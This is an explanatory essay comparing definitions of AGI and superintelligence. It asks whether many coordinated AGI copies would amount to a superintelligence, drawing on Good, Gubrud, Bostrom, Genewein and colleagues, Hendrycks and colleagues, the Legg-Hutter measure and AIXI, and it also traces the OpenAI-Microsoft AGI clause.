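# Definitions of AGI and superintelligence, and whether a group of AGIs would be superintelligent

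## What is being claimed about groups of AGIs?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence, often shortened to ASI, is AI that far exceeds humans across nearly all of them. Some writers on AI think that many AGIs working together would already be a superintelligence, even if none of them were individually smarter than a person.

Suppose a company has built an AI that does mental work about as well as an ordinary adult. It can read a contract, plan a delivery route, write a passable program and learn a new job from instructions. Hardly anyone would call it superintelligent. The company then runs a hundred thousand copies and has them work together on one job, such as designing a new drug. Some copies divide up the work, most of them do it, and others check the results. They don't sleep, and each can read what the others have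 written within seconds. People disagree about whether the group is superintelligent or only comparable to a very large organization of people.

### Models, instances and agents

A model is a trained program, in practice a large file of numbers and the code that uses them. An instance is one running copy of a model, and as many can run at once as the hardware allows. An agent is an instance that works through a task over many steps, with a goal and tools such as a web browser or a way to run code. A multi-agent system is several agents that divide work, communicate and combine their results. A "group of AGIs" is many AGI instances, identical or different, working on shared tasks.

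Training compute is the computation used to build a model, and inference compute is the computation used to run it. A developer pays for training once and after that pays only for inference, so the hundred-thousandth copy of an AI needs only a computer to run on. A human organisation that wants another member has to find someone who has already spent some twenty years growing up and going to school. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, that an AI's memory can be copied along with its code. If one instance has spent a month learning a job, its owner can have a hundred thousand instances that know the job.

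Genewein and colleagues estimate how quickly the number of affordable AGI instances could grow by multiplying three yearly growth rates: about 1.5 times for the computing power a dollar buys, 2.5 times for investment in hardware, and 3 times for the efficiency of algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold a year. If the first AGI were so expensive that its owner could run only one instance, growth at that rate would allow a hundred thousand after five years. If spending on hardware stopped growing, they still expect the cost of a fixed workload to fall at least fourfold a year. At fourfold, the same increase would take a little over eight years. These are extrapolations from roughly a decade of data, and Genewein and colleagues warn that more advanced AIs may need much more computation per instance, which would reduce the number that could be run.

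### Where the two words come from

Irving John Good, a mathematician at Oxford, described the idea of a superintelligence before the word existed. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He was comparing the machine with a single person, the cleverest there is. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion".

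Good also discussed an objection that bears on groups. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that a machine only as intelligent as a person would not be worth building, because people already have an easier way to produce human brains. Good agreed that a machine with ordinary abilities would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost. He gave no argument for the factor of two, so it is best read as a guess.

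Bowden's remark is persuasive only if machines arrive one at a time, as babies do. Gubrud (1997) argued that they need not in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper that discusses arms races and contains the first known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence". He used the phrase for AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and are usable in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. Such a machine, he observed, could be copied without a twenty-year education, in numbers limited only by manufacturing. "Armies of them can be networked and harnessed to large, complex problems," he wrote. He thought that merely reproducing human intelligence would probably mean surpassing human capability.

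The claim about groups is about as old as the term AGI, but Gubrud gave it only a few sentences. He also relied on other advantages, such as tirelessness, direct access to databases and electronic signals a million times faster than those of neurons. He did not say how far beyond human capability an army of AGIs would get, which is what the present dispute is mostly about.

Gubrud's phrase did not catch on, and others arrived at it again independently. As Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, tells it, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book around 2002 on approaches to broadly capable AI and were struggling for a title. Their working title was "Real AI", which he told MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was too edgy, because narrow AI is real AI too. He asked friends for something better, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial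 General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. (He dates the book to 2005; the catalogue date is 2007.)

*Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007) used its title as the name for a research programme aimed explicitly at engineering general intelligence, whereas most AI research addressed single tasks. The futurist Ray Kurzweil used "strong AI" in much the same sense, but in philosophy that term already referred to a thesis about whether machines have minds. The new name emphasized breadth without specifying an exact level of ability, and Goertzel himself doubted that any real system could be totally general.

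Legg later co-founded DeepMind and co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*. AGI has meanwhile become a corporate target, but the term "AGI" has not become much more exact, and Fortune (2026) still called it "stubbornly amorphous". METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, says in its briefing *AGI* that the term commonly means a hypothetical system that matches or exceeds human capabilities across the vast majority of cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. Much of the variation is in whether the system is compared with a median adult or a top expert.

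The philosopher Nick Bostrom published an influential definition of "superintelligence" at about the time of Gubrud's paper. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998) defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, and counts wisdom and social skills among them as well as creativity in science. The definition allows the intellect to run on an ensemble of networked computers. But it excludes companies and the scientific community, because they are not intellects and because they do worse than a single human brain in many fields. For example, Bostrom noted that nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

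Of those two reasons, the one about conversation seems not to apply to the hundred thousand copies, since any copy can speak for the rest, and a group of generalists could do at least as well as one person at nearly everything. The other reason is harder to dismiss, because extra computing power does not settle whether a hundred thousand instances make up one intellect or only a hundred thousand small ones.

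### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

By 2014, Bostrom accepted that a group could be superintelligent. His book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms that a superintelligence might take, and most later writing on the subject uses the same three.

The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Speed superintelligence* describes a speed superintelligence as able to do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. A mind like an engineer's but a thousand times faster would do a year of round-the-clock thinking in under nine hours. Given enough time, the engineer could come up with every idea that the faster mind had.

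A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose overall performance vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains. If "cognitive system" includes human organisations, which seems the natural reading, the hundred thousand copies would qualify if they far outdid existing firms, universities and laboratories at most of what those bodies do. Excelling only at drug design would not be enough. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, the collective form is especially good at tasks that people can split into parts and work on in parallel, and it can be improved either by adding members or by organising them better.

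Bostrom's remaining form is quality superintelligence. The forum's entry *Quality superintelligence* describes it as a system at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent, so that it can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot. The usual illustration is the difference between humans and other animals. A troop of chimpanzees would not understand algebra even if it were larger or had more time, and the gap between a quality superintelligence and us would be roughly like the gap between us and chimpanzees.

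One system could combine more than one of these forms. For example, a hundred thousand AGIs on fast hardware would gain from both number and speed. But copying an AGI does not obviously improve the quality of its intelligence, since every copy has the same limits as the original. Someone may therefore accept that a group of AGIs could be a collective superintelligence and still deny that it could do everything people fear or hope a superintelligence would do.

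### By definition, in practice, or by building one

People who say that many AGIs would amount to a superintelligence can mean different things, and evidence for one claim may not support another.

People who say that a group of AGIs would be superintelligent may mean that enough AGIs working together are a superintelligence by definition. Whether that is right depends on how the two terms are defined. If an AGI must match the top expert in every field, and a superintelligence need only outperform every individual human, the claim looks strong. Even one AGI comes close to superintelligence on these definitions, because no human is a top expert in everything. But if an AGI need only match the median person, a hundred thousand AGIs are equivalent to a large workforce of median people, and nothing in the definition makes them more than that. Genewein and colleagues define AGI by comparison with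 the median person and require an artificial superintelligence (ASI) to outperform large collectives of human experts. They accept that a single ASI may consist of millions of instances. On their definitions, a group of AGIs can be a superintelligence but isn't one automatically.

Or they may mean that a group of AGIs would become superintelligent in practice, once somebody assembled and ran it. This prediction about performance could turn out false, because the copies might interfere with one another, all make the same mistake, or face problems that can't be divided into parts. Genewein and colleagues treat large collectives of agents as one of four possible routes from AGI to ASI, along with scaling up existing methods, finding new ones, and AI that improves AI. They also discuss what might slow or block each route.

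Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, put the odds of 100,000 current AI agents building Nvidia at "0%", R&D World reported. His estimate is about current agents, so it does not refute a claim about AGIs. If each agent were as able as one of Nvidia's engineers or managers, zero would be hard to defend, because people of that ability did build Nvidia. But a group that built another Nvidia would only have equalled a human organisation. The practical claim requires the group to far surpass such organisations in nearly every domain.

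The remaining possibility is that the AGIs would do AI research and build a superintelligence. This is Good's intelligence explosion, carried out by a large group. METR similarly writes that AGI development could lead to superintelligence, especially if AI systems automate advances in AI research. The superintelligence would be a later system with a new design, and the group that built it might be remarkable only at AI research. Whether the group would succeed depends on how hard further progress in AI turns out to be, which has little to do with whether a hundred thousand minds together form a greater one. This is a different claim and is not part of the rest of the argument.

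### Why it matters

If the practical claim holds, anyone who had an AGI could get to superintelligence without further inventions. They would need only more computers, the electricity to run them, and a good way of organising the copies. This could happen soon after the first AGI, because training a large model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so a company that has just trained an AGI will probably have the hardware to run a great many copies. If the claim fails, there might be a long period in which AGIs are plentiful and useful, much as an enormous number of extra workers would be, but superintelligence would still require discoveries that nobody has made.

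The answer also affects how rules should be written. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI that covers 101 definitions across 69 terms for advanced AI, warns that a law's key term can stop matching what lawmakers cared about. In the 1990s, the United States controlled exports of "high-performance computers", with an initial threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Chips improved so quickly that officials had to revise the threshold six times within a decade. A rule about AGI and superintelligence could also fail if it applied only when a developer trained a new and more capable model, because it would miss a company that got from AGI to superintelligence by renting more computers.

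## How is AGI defined?

Nearly every definition of AGI compares a machine with people, but definitions differ in what they compare and which people they choose. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) compares three company definitions. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman has written that people often see AGI as the point at which an AI can match humans at all tasks. Google DeepMind defines AGI as AI that is at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, and OpenAI defines it as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A machine that could match humans at everything except composing music would meet Google DeepMind's definition but not the one Suleyman describes. "Humans" could mean the best person at each task, an average person or somebody picked at random, and Fletcher and Khan note that some discussions seem to mean all of humanity.

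### Economic work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To apply this definition, someone would have to list paid work, weight it by value, and check whether AI does most of it better than people and with little guidance. Each step is open to dispute. "Most" could refer to jobs, hours or wages. If nursing and bricklaying count, a system without a body may fail however clever it is. "Systems" is plural, so a group of AIs could perhaps meet the definition even if no single one did.

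Fletcher and Khan describe a more exact version from Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. In his "Economic Turing Test", an AI does a job without revealing that it is an AI, and it passes if the employer decides to hire it. Mann would say that "transformative AI", a term he prefers to AGI, has arrived once AI can pass this test for half of all jobs, weighted by money.

For several years a lot of money depended on when OpenAI reached AGI. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 and received a licence to its "pre-AGI technologies", but its commercial rights were to end if OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause through the companies' announcements. The charter's definition was too loose for a contract. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that a 2023 agreement used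 a financial test instead, under which OpenAI would have AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of a 2025 essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, gives the figure as revenue, but The Information's account of the documents refers to profits. The difference is large because a company can take in $100 billion and still lose money.

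Under the terms that Microsoft (2025) announced in October, OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until a panel of experts verified that AGI had arrived. The amended agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April removed this condition. The payments run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence through 2032. Willison interpreted this as the end of the AGI clause, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reported that the clause was gone.

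METR lists another economic test, from Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, who associates AGI with 10% economic growth. Growth and profit are easier to measure than intelligence, but they depend on prices, regulation and how quickly firms adopt new tools. A very capable AI that few firms had adopted would fail Nadella's test, and a narrow but popular product might pass the profit test.

### Levels of performance

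Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023 to grade AI systems by level instead of setting a single threshold for AGI. They consider how well a system performs and how wide a range of tasks it can do. There are five levels of performance. An Emerging AGI is about as good as an unskilled person at a broad range of non-physical tasks. A Competent AGI reaches the median of skilled adults at most of these tasks, an Expert AGI reaches the 90th percentile, and a Virtuoso AGI reaches the 99th. A Superhuman AGI outperforms everybody. METR reports that this scheme put ChatGPT and Google's Gemini at the Emerging level.

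In practice, an evaluator would pick a set of tasks, find people who can do each one, and see where the AI ranks among them. Restricting the comparison to skilled people makes a large difference. The median adult cannot program, so a system that writes ten working lines of code is above the human median but well below the median programmer. Fletcher and Khan complain that the scheme doesn't specify which tasks count or how to sample them. A system might be Competent on one reasonable list of tasks and only Emerging on another.

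### Tests of human cognitive abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines an AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The tasks for measuring these abilities come from the study of human intelligence. The paper's many co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, who has criticised many claims about AI progress.

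Hendrycks and colleagues start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together across people. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, and they use ten: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. Each counts for 10% of the total score, and 100% means AGI.

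Each of the ten abilities is divided into narrower ones, which are scored separately. The ten points for reasoning, for example, are split into two for deduction, four for induction, two for understanding what other people know and believe, and one each for planning and adaptation. The adaptation task is a card-sorting test in which the subject has to work out an unstated rule from feedback on each attempt. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, scored seven out of ten for reasoning, losing two points on induction and one on adaptation.

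Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples, rather than supplying a fixed set of questions. A person then tests the AI by hand with whatever materials seem best at the time. This makes it harder for a company to train a model on the answers, but two graders can arrive at different scores.

They graded GPT-4, from 2023, at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. GPT-5 got 10 out of 10 for reading and writing and for mathematics, 9 for general knowledge, 4 for working memory and 3 for speed. Both models got zero for storing long-term memories, which includes recalling the next day how a user's draft novel ended. AI researchers call an uneven profile like this "jagged".

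Developers can hide some of the gaps by giving a model a very long document to work from, so that it seems to remember a project, or by connecting it to a search engine, so that it makes fewer things up. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they make AI look more general than it is. The long document, for example, becomes expensive and unreliable when a task requires weeks of accumulated experience. People also keep notes and look things up, so allowing these workarounds seems fair in a test of useful work, but Hendrycks and colleagues are trying to measure the abilities themselves.

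A single total can mislead even without such workarounds. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises the scoring for letting strengths offset weaknesses. Multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a zero. Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this. They write that an AI with 90% overall but zero for storing memories would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores along with the total.

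*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which sets out a way to judge claims that AGI has arrived, rates this definition highly for specifying exactly which humans it refers to. It also finds the definition ambiguous about whether an AI may pass by answering when prompted or must be able to act on its own.

### Learning, and reward across all tasks

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 against measuring intelligence by skill. As Fletcher and Khan summarise him, developers can make a system perform well on a task by giving it enough training data, and the result may reveal little about how well the system would cope with something new. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills. Suppose two programs learn a new card game and end up playing it equally well, but one needed ten practice games and the other ten million. On Chollet's view,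 the first is much more intelligent.

Applying the definition means giving a system tasks unlike any it has met, and accounting for what it already knew and how much it practiced. That is hard with a commercial model, because outsiders rarely know what was in its training data. Making copies of a system also matters less by this measure than it does in economic terms. A hundred thousand instances could split up the practice and finish sooner, but they would be more efficient learners than one instance only if they learned more from each game.

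Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had gone further in 2007 with a measure that doesn't mention humans. They consider every environment that a computer could simulate. In each one an agent makes observations, takes actions and receives rewards, and its intelligence is a weighted sum of how well it does:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

The agent, π (pi), can be any rule for choosing an action based on what has happened so far. Υ (upsilon) is its intelligence score. Each μ (mu) is one environment, and E is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward cannot exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the expected total reward for agent π in environment μ.

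K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) therefore gives simpler environments more weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. Without some such weighting, the sum over infinitely many environments could be infinite.

Nobody can calculate the score of a real system, because there is no general method for computing K. The formula also sets no threshold for AGI. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, use it mainly to support the idea that intelligence lies on a continuum from human level to far beyond. They add that the measure suits a learning method better than a finished model, since it rewards an agent for what it learns along the way. One might also object that the measure gives the most weight to tiny, abstract environments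 where few people care how well an AI does.

However, the formula does not require π to be a single program. If a hundred thousand instances received observations and chose actions through one interface, the formula would score the group in the same way as an individual, whether or not the group was one mind.

### The median person and the top expert

Two recent works on the future of AI require very different levels of ability for AGI. Genewein and colleagues require a system to match the median human on most cognitive tasks. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre defines "full" AGI as a system that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of a top expert, and can also learn new skills and apply its knowledge to new fields. He acknowledges that no human meets this standard, and compares it to the intelligence that a large group of top experts would have if they could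 be combined.

Aguirre calls lesser systems "human-competitive" if they perform at an average human level, and "expert-competitive" if they perform most tasks as well as a human expert, with limited autonomy. His examples of human-competitive AI are OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5, both from 2024. METR's own definition, which is close to his expert levels, is AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, including complex projects that last for months.

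People can agree about what a machine can do and still disagree about whether it has surpassed AGI, because they define the term differently. Suppose a machine equaled the best human expert in every field but never did better. Aguirre would call it an AGI. Genewein and colleagues would place it beyond AGI, since they write that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between AGI and ASI as they use the terms.

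The two bars are probably closer in practice than they look. Today's models are already superhuman at many tasks, and Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be too. They use "median" for the level a system must reach on most tasks, so its best abilities could be much higher. A hundred thousand such AGIs would therefore differ from a hundred thousand median people. Each might be an outstanding mathematician, for example, but only passable at planning. The group would start with a great deal of expertise, but every copy would have it in the same areas.

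### Has AGI arrived?

The table applies all these definitions to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship model, and gives the verdicts that seem to follow from the available evidence. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026) declares that Astra is an AGI. Forrester, a consultancy, had published its definition of "competent AGI" 13 months earlier, so it did not choose the definition to fit the model. But the definition sets a low bar, since it only requires the AI to be effective within a specific domain and under close supervision. Forrester itself says that today's models do not negotiate trade-offs, adapt to a user's preferences over months, or build up the shared context that a colleague would.

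| Definition | Is GPT-6 Astra an AGI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Forrester: effective in one domain, with supervision | Yes | It meets the definition in Forrester's judgement |
| Morris and colleagues: five levels | Yes, at the lowest level at least | ChatGPT already counted as an Emerging AGI |
| Genewein and colleagues: median human on most cognitive tasks | Probably not | They consider current models not yet general enough |
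| OpenAI's charter: most economically valuable work | Probably not | A system that needs close supervision is not highly autonomous |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: well-educated adult | Probably not | It would need full marks for long-term memory as well as everything else |
| Aguirre: top expert at essentially everything | No | It would have to match the best humans at planning, management and learning on the job |
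| $100 billion in profits | Unclear | The test concerned what a system could earn, which is hard to establish |
| Chollet: efficiency in learning skills | No verdict | The definition sets no threshold, and outsiders don't know how the model was prepared |
| Legg and Hutter: reward across all computable tasks | No verdict | Nobody can compute the score, and there is no threshold |

The August 2026 copy of the project's website had no score from Hendrycks and colleagues for any model newer than GPT-5, so 57% is out of date and Astra would probably do better. But the memory tests measure something close to the adaptation over months that Forrester finds missing, and a model that got nothing on them could not score above 90%. The verdict on the median human is less certain. Genewein and colleagues knew how strong the best models had become, since their report mentions an AI producing hundreds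 of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, but they still wrote that current models were not general enough.

Forrester was not the first to announce AGI. According to Fletcher and Khan, Elon Musk claimed in his lawsuit against OpenAI that GPT-4 and two of its variants had already achieved a form of it. The claim was convenient for an opponent of OpenAI because Microsoft's rights were supposed to end at AGI. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, has also suggested that some current models have reached a kind of AGI, noting that Claude's coding is comparable to that of her company's top engineers. But coding is only one field, and a machine could be the best in the world at it without being general.

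In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd argues that we don't. He considers a definition that requires people to prefer an AI to a human for almost any job, and he thinks this is clearly not the case. He was writing about models such as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out several months before Astra, so his examples may have aged. Some reply that the raw intelligence is already there and needs only the right "scaffolding", the software around a model that lets it act as an agent. Todd thinks that some of the gaps are in the raw skills. Even if they weren't, he says, building the scaffolding is a big part of the challenge, and we do not have AGI until somebody has built it. Similarly, one could say that if a group of AGIs needs the right organisation to be superintelligent, it isn't superintelligent until someone knows how to organise it.

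Forecasts of AGI, like announcements of it, are hard to compare when they use different definitions. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought that a score of 100% was unlikely within the next year. Forrester wrote in 2026 that AGI had come a year earlier than anybody had thought remotely possible, although Musk's lawyers had thought it possible. The two statements hardly conflict, because the first is about an AI with all the main abilities of an educated adult and the second is about a useful assistant that needs supervision. Someone forecasting METR's version, which includes months-long expert projects, should give a later date than someone forecasting Forrester's, even if they expect the same progress. If a survey about when AGI will arrive doesn't define it, the spread of answers partly reflects disagreement about what the word means.

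### Should people stop using the term?

It might therefore be better to drop the term. Aguirre himself sees two problems with "human-level" intelligence. People differ too much at any kind of cognitive work for there to be a single human level, and intelligence has many dimensions, so an AI will be far better than people in some and still worse in others. Fletcher and Khan go further and argue that companies' definitions are political instruments. A company that defines AGI by economic value draws attention to what its products can earn, and one that treats AGI as a step in a longer process can put off awkward questions about it. They add that the clause in the Microsoft contract, while it was in force, may have rewarded delay and vagueness about what the models could do.

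The history of that contract is probably the best practical evidence against the term. Two companies with billions of dollars at stake had strong reason to find a definition they could both apply. They first used a profit figure, then relied on a panel of experts, and finally arranged the payments so that they did not depend on AGI. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the principles Sam Altman published in April also put less emphasis on a future AGI and more on the present than the 2018 charter did.

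Reaching AGI might also not matter much in itself. Genewein and colleagues mention Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI may be a "normal technology". In that case, AGI might have profound effects, but they would be no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and slow enough for societies to adapt. If so, knowing when a model reached AGI would not help a government much.

The main reply is that regulators need thresholds to decide which systems require a safety test or a licence, and they cannot wait for philosophers to agree on what intelligence is. Laws often use imperfect thresholds, such as a voting age of 18. Aguirre accepts that his labels simplify, but defends them because they correspond to points at which AI's effects on society would change sharply.

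This is a good argument for having thresholds, but it does not show that one of them should be AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues, whose paper defines AGI, also list several more specific kinds of AI that could arrive before or after it. "Pandemic AI" could engineer and produce a new pathogen that could cause a pandemic. "Cyberwarfare AI" could carry out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure, and "recursive AI" could conduct all of AI research and development without human input. A regulator worried about pandemics would do better to test for pandemic AI than to wait for a model with a perfect score on memory and hearing.

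Thresholds of this kind also apply more easily to groups. If a rule depends on whether a developer's systems can do AI research without people, the natural test covers everything the developer runs, including all the copies working together. The natural test of whether an AI matches an educated adult uses a single instance, so running another hundred thousand copies does not change the result.

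## How is superintelligence defined, and compared with whom?

Definitions of AGI mostly compare a machine with one person, but they differ over how capable that person is. Some definitions of superintelligence compare the machine with the best individual, some with a large organisation, and a few perhaps with everyone alive.

Many definitions of superintelligence don't name a comparison group. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) writes that if AGI matches human performance at all tasks, superintelligence goes far beyond that performance. An AI could be far beyond a typical employee of Microsoft, where Suleyman works, and still be far behind Microsoft as a whole. Bostrom's wording became less specific. In 1998 he compared a superintelligence with the best human brains, but a later definition of his, quoted in *AI as IA* (2025), requires an intellect that "greatly exceeds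 the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". "Humans" there could mean average people, experts or institutions.

### From the best individual to all of humanity

The lowest bar in common use is the best individual human. The top level of the five-level scheme of Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, uses this bar. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces their table, in which a Level 5 system "outperforms 100% of humans" and a general system at that level is an artificial superintelligence. METR instead writes of "100% of skilled humans". Restricting the comparison to skilled people matters a great deal at the median but not at the top, since an AI that beats all the skilled people also beats everyone else. The size of the margin does matter, because an AI slightly better than the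 champion in every field would reach Level 5 but might not meet Bostrom's requirement of being "much smarter" than the best brains.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, sets a similar standard without using the word superintelligence. He describes a "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, such as biology, mathematics and writing. This standard is slightly easier to meet than Level 5, because a Nobel Prize winner need not be the best person in the field.

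The *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety non-profit, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. An accompanying paragraph of context says that companies aim to build superintelligence that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", but the sentence calling for the ban does not define the term.

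Outperforming "all humans" could mean outperforming each person individually or outperforming everyone working together. The signatories probably meant the first, because people rarely speak of humanity as performing a task, but the text fits either reading.

*Keep the Future Human* is clearer that the competitor is a group. Aguirre defines superintelligence as AI that far surpasses human capabilities across all domains and outperforms "collective human expertise". *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) tries to make a comparison of this kind measurable. An AI and a team of experts do the same tasks under the same limits on cost and equipment. For each family of tasks, an evaluator takes the average gap in quality and divides it by the standard error, which indicates how far off the average might be by chance. The AI passes if the result reaches a threshold such as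 2. (It must also keep improving itself and score near the maximum on measures of coordination and physical embodiment.)

This makes "surpasses" exact but leaves out "far", so an AI could pass by a margin that nobody would notice in practice. Suppose the gap between the AI and the experts varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 100 tasks, the standard error is 1 point, so an average lead of 2 points is enough to pass. With 10,000 tasks, a lead of 0.2 points is enough.

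None of these definitions clearly requires an AI to outperform all of humanity working together. Aguirre comes closest when he says that a superintelligence could perform intellectual feats that no human "or even collection of humans" can, which could be read to include humanity as a whole.

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) presents an economic model of firms that employ people and AIs. An ASI in the model exceeds every human at each productive skill and at coordination, and it coordinates so well that a larger organisation always produces more per member than a smaller one. This definition compares the AI with individuals, but it also includes a condition on how well the AI's copies work together. Shane Legg co-authored this paper, Morris and colleagues' and Genewein and colleagues', and each uses a different standard for superintelligence, so the variety of definitions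 doesn't come only from disagreement between rival camps.

| Compared with | What a superintelligence must do | What the definition leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The best individual | Bostrom (1998): be much smarter than the best brains in practically every field | How much is "much" |
| The best individual | Morris and colleagues: outperform 100% of humans | Whether a tiny lead is enough |
| The best individual, with a condition on teamwork | Imas and colleagues: exceed everyone at every skill, and gain from every increase in size | How far above everyone it must be |
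| "All humans" | *Statement on Superintelligence*: significantly outperform them on essentially all cognitive tasks | Whether the humans compete singly or together |
| Combined expertise | *Keep the Future Human*: outperform collective human expertise in all domains | How many experts, and how well organised |
| Tens of thousands of coordinated experts | Genewein and colleagues: outdo ten years of their work with 2010 technology, in perhaps a tenth of the time | What to do about tasks that nobody can speed up |
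| All humanity together | Aguirre's stronger wording: perform feats that no collection of humans can | Whether humanity could organise itself for the task |

### Ten years with 2010 technology

Genewein and colleagues give the most concrete version of the high bar. An ASI must reliably outperform hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who have the technology and culture of 2010 and spend ten years on a single problem. Such a group is roughly the size of a specialised research field or a large corporation. The ASI should also be faster, "say by a factor of 10 or more".

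Genewein and colleagues fix the starting date at 2010 because human performance improves as people get better tools. One engineer with a computer can do calculations that a roomful of engineers with slide rules could not. AI is also a tool. If humans could use any tool they were able to invent, they could match an ASI at any task by building an ASI and giving it the task, so nothing could outperform them. The researchers judge that ten years from 2010 is too little time for people to build an ASI.

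A fixed date also has a drawback, because organisations keep improving after it. An AI might outdo a drug company of 2010 but not a current one whose chemists use AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. People who want to know whether an AI could displace today's companies need a more recent benchmark.

The time limit causes a different problem, because some experiments can't be sped up. Genewein and colleagues themselves list the pace of the physical world among the limits on any ASI. If a trial has to follow patients for five years, an ASI can't finish it in six months unless a simulation can replace the trial. It seems best to apply the factor of ten only to thinking and to work that can go faster.

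Nobody could run this test literally, because it would mean taking modern tools away from tens of thousands of experts and waiting a decade. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* lists difficulty of measurement among the drawbacks of terms like AGI and superintelligence, and this definition is an extreme case. It is more useful for conveying how much ability "superintelligence" implies.

Genewein and colleagues considered another test, "human obsolescence", under which an AI could count as an ASI if it did as well alone as it did with help from a large group of humans. Suppose an AI designs better drugs than any company, but human chemists can still improve one in a hundred of its designs. It might well meet the 2010 standard at drug design, but it would fail the human obsolescence test. Genewein and colleagues set the test aside partly because it sets a higher bar, perhaps much higher if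 people can use AI to amplify their own abilities long after AI has passed the 2010 standard.

They also think the test encourages the mistake of calling humans "obsolete". Even if people could add nothing to an AI's thinking, it would still take people to decide which problems were worth solving and to use the AI to produce things that people find worthwhile.

### The upper limit

Genewein and colleagues also set a theoretical upper limit on intelligence, using AIXI. AIXI is an ideal agent that gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of reward across all computable environments.

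AIXI begins without knowing what kind of world it is in. It considers every world that a computer program could simulate possible, and initially gives more weight to worlds with shorter programs. After each action, it observes what happens and lowers the weight of worlds that don't fit the observation. It then picks the action with the highest expected long-run reward across all the worlds that are still possible.

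Suppose AIXI faces a machine with two buttons, and the left button has paid out ten times in a row. "The left button always pays" needs a shorter program than "the left button pays ten times and then stops", because the second program has to contain the number ten. AIXI therefore assigns the simpler rule a higher probability, but still gives the other some probability. It will try the right button if what it might learn is worth more than the payout it would give up, but never merely because the button is new.

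No agent can beat AIXI on average across all these worlds, but a specialist may do better in a particular world, as a chess program might at chess. A fair comparison with a trained AI would give AIXI the same training data.

AIXI is incomputable, so no computer can run it exactly. Programs can approximate it, and in theory they get closer with more computing power. But brute-force approximations need very rapidly growing amounts of computation for steady gains in intelligence, so they are of little practical use.

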